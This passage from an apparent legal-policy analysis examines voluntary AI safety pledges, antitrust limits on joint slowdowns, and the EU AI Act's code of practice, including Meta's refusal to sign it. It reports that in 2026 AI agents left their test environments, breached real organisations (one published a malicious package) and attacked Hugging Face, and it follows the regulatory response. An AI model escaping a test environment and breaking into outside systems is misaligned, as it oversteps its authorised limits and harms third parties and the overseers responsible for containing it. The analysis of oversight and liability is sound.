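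Musk's post is an acknowledgement and does not commit xAI to anything. Altman's statement is a promise, but it probably did not create a contract with Anthropic. Amodei had not offered his commitment in exchange for one from OpenAI, and Altman gave no terms, such as the number of evaluators or what they may see. If Anthropic dismissed its evaluators next year, OpenAI could say that it had promised only to match Anthropic and now had nothing to match. A customer who had chosen OpenAI because it advertised its evaluators would have a stronger legal argument than Anthropic.

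American antitrust law also gives companies a reason to avoid making such promises look like a deal. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warns that the Accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Trump's signature would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and gone along with it.

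Courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as an illegal agreement, so each company is safer if it makes its own decision and can show its reasons. Hiring evaluators is also much easier to defend than halting training together, because it does not restrict what customers can buy. But a pause gives rivals little reassurance unless each can count on the others to pause too, and antitrust lawyers worry about that kind of understanding. A statute that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem.

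### The incident disclosures of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the Accord's promise about hacking with disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

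Anthropic's disclosure did not legally oblige Meta or Google to publish their own incidents, because it reported past events and made no promises for Anthropic or its competitors. The three pledges do not commit companies to publish incidents either. The Seoul signatories promised only "to work toward information sharing", the Chinese companies promised procedures for responding to security incidents, and reports under the Accord go to a company's own board.

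Securities law does not usually require disclosure either. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although omitting a fact can violate it if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. A developer that had said nothing about escaped agents could therefore often stay silent. It could be liable, however, if it told investors that its test environments had never failed when its own logs recorded a break-in.

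Statutes can require a report, but they may not cover this kind of incident. The California law mainly covers events involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so it may not apply when an agent enters a company's network without hurting anyone. It also keeps incident reports out of public records. Other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, may require a warning to the people affected, but that duty depends on the data involved, not on what a rival has published.

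The disclosures are more likely to affect how carefully developers must run their tests. After July 2026, no large developer can plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving a test and breaking into a stranger's computers. If this happens again, a court can ask why the company had not isolated its agents better, whether the company made one of the disclosures or, like Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, did not. The court would be enforcing an ordinary duty to take reasonable care, and the earlier reports would be evidence that the danger was known.

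Repeated disclosures could also become an industry custom, which would help someone harmed by a later incident argue that a careful developer warns others promptly. A few reports in one summer are weak evidence of such a custom, partly because companies did not all face the same choice. Hugging Face had announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI identified the cause, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once it knew. A developer whose agent broke in somewhere unnoticed would be under much less pressure to disclose it.

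## The European Union's code of practice and Meta's refusal

Meta has signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under a statute, the EU's AI Act. Meta still has those duties, but it cannot use the code to show that it is meeting them.

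### How the code fits into the AI Act

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations to train and can generate language, images or video, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name (a "provider"), wherever it is based.

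The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires all providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, published by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Providers must:

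- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

Neither article specifies which tests are state of the art or how many days amount to undue delay. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that would fill such gaps, and published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

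A provider may use the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification. Following that standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. Signing the code does not, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

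### What a signatory and a non-signatory must do

Two companies that have each trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and want to sell it in the EU have the same duties, even if only one has signed the code. Both must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that they will, and both may argue that their model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, both have all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but the signatory and the non-signatory show compliance differently.

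| Task | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how it manages risks | Writes a safety framework, and a report on the model, as the code describes | Reports its own measures and explains why they satisfy the Act |
| Testing | Follows the code, which generally requires independent external evaluators as well as internal tests | Chooses its own state-of-the-art methods, which the Commission then assesses |
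| Reporting a serious incident | Meets the code's deadlines, which run from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Reports without undue delay |
| Dealing with the AI Office | Mostly answers questions about whether it follows the code | Can expect more requests for information and for access to the model |
| Facing a fine | The Commission takes its commitments under the code into account | Has no such commitments to cite |

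The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code suggests that non-signatories carry out a "gap analysis", comparing their own measures with those in the code. A company that rejects the code may therefore have to go through it measure by measure anyway. For example, the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A non-signatory that took three weeks would not have broken the code, but it would need a good argument that three weeks was not undue delay.

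Signatories can also leave at any time, but they would then have to prove their compliance in the same way as a company that never signed.

### Who signed and who did not

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

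Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025), and objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Most leading Western developers had signed by August 2026, and Euronews (2026) still described Meta as the notable exception.

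Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, and a recital in the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that providers may choose either. The code goes further and makes external evaluation the norm. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act requires the use of external experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She may have been speaking loosely, or the Commission may think that evaluation without outsiders is no longer state of the art. Either way, Meta would be unwise to assume that it can ignore a measure just because it appears only in the code.

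The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because refusing leaves a company less certain of what the Commission will accept. But signing also carries a risk, because a signatory that misses one of the code's detailed commitments gives the Commission easy evidence against it, whereas Meta can defend its own methods as a whole.

The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU, which the Commission takes to include downloads as well as online services. Their duties depend on the model. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 took several times 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, which makes it a general-purpose model but leaves it below the threshold for systemic risk. Developers that release such models under a genuinely open licence need not produce most of the technical documentation, but they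 still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

If DeepSeek offered a model with systemic risk in the EU, it could cite the testing it does under the Chinese safety commitments it signed, but the Commission would judge whether that testing satisfied Article 55.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise breaches of these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a formal request for information or giving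 a misleading answer.

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests. The Commission did not name the recipients, so Meta may have been among them.

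*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests in October about their agents' break-ins that summer, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It sent more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked complete information.

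KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that unnamed sources said in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine against any provider under these rules, and no proceedings against Meta were publicly known.

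### Whether the code is compulsory in effect

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission in 2025 of forcing American companies to sign the code. The Commission maintains that the code is voluntary and that companies can comply in other ways.

The accusation is plausible because a company that refuses to sign has to design its own measures, justify them and answer more questions, without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept. The code is also the only detailed text that the Commission has endorsed for this purpose. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes from the August requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply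 with "its three chapters another way". The Act itself refers only to compliance with the legal duties, so his wording suggests that the code has become the standard for all providers.

But a company can still use other methods to comply with Article 55. If Meta hired no external evaluators but gave a separate internal team full access to its models and the power to block a release, the Commission could not fine it just for departing from the code. The Commission would have to show that Meta's evaluation fell short of Article 55. Meta could challenge that finding before the EU's Court of Justice, which is not bound by the Commission's guidelines.

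Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that expect formal proceedings, both signed the whole code. This is limited evidence that refusing is safe, since the Commission has had its powers for only a few months and turned to these companies because of known incidents. But it suggests that the Commission cares more about what a company's models have done than about whether the company signed.

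The American charge is therefore wrong about signing but partly right about content. Meta is free not to sign, but in practice its own measures will probably have to achieve much of what the code's would. Its position resembles that of a state outside the climate treaties, which the International Court of Justice said must show that its own policies meet its duties under customary international law.

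The Commission could make the code harder to avoid by adopting a legal act under Article 56 that gives it "general validity" throughout the EU. The AI Act does not specify whether a provider could then still comply by other means. If it could not, Meta would have to follow a code it had refused to sign, but the Commission's legal act would bind it, not the code itself.

### Models outside the EU market

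The Act's duties begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the rules don't cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Company E could therefore avoid Articles 53 and 55 by selling only in other countries. It would have to stop offering its model to Europeans on its own website and keep it out of European apps and cloud services, and it would lose a large market. If one of its agents broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon, the victims could still turn to French criminal and liability law, but the AI Office could not demand E's safety tests.

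The Act applies less clearly to models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) recognises an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission does not extend this exception to models with systemic risk, but its explanation concerns models that a provider builds into a system it sells or puts into service. A powerful model used only inside a laboratory in California may therefore fall outside the Act, even if its developer uses it to design the next model.

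The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may test this limit. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, and Article 55 includes risks from a model's development. The Commission's argument would be strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to explain how a provider could have duties for a model that the Act's definition excludes.

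The Act places no duties on governments outside the EU, including those of the United States and China, although their companies do have duties under it. These governments can object or retaliate, and Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Accords without a statute

Without the AI Act, Meta would have had nothing more to do after refusing to sign the code. Microsoft, for example, stayed out of the White House Accord, and nobody can require it to show that its controls are as good as those the signatories promised.

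Governments could give other informal accords similar force by passing a law before or after the accord is made. For example, A could require every company that sells AI services there to report serious incidents promptly, and accept meeting the 72-hour deadline in its declaration with B as proof of promptness. If E took ten days to report, it would have to persuade A's regulator that ten days was prompt enough.

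Such a law needs a text precise enough to compare with a company's conduct, so the Seoul commitments would serve better than the Bletchley Declaration. But if A were a small country, E might stop selling there.
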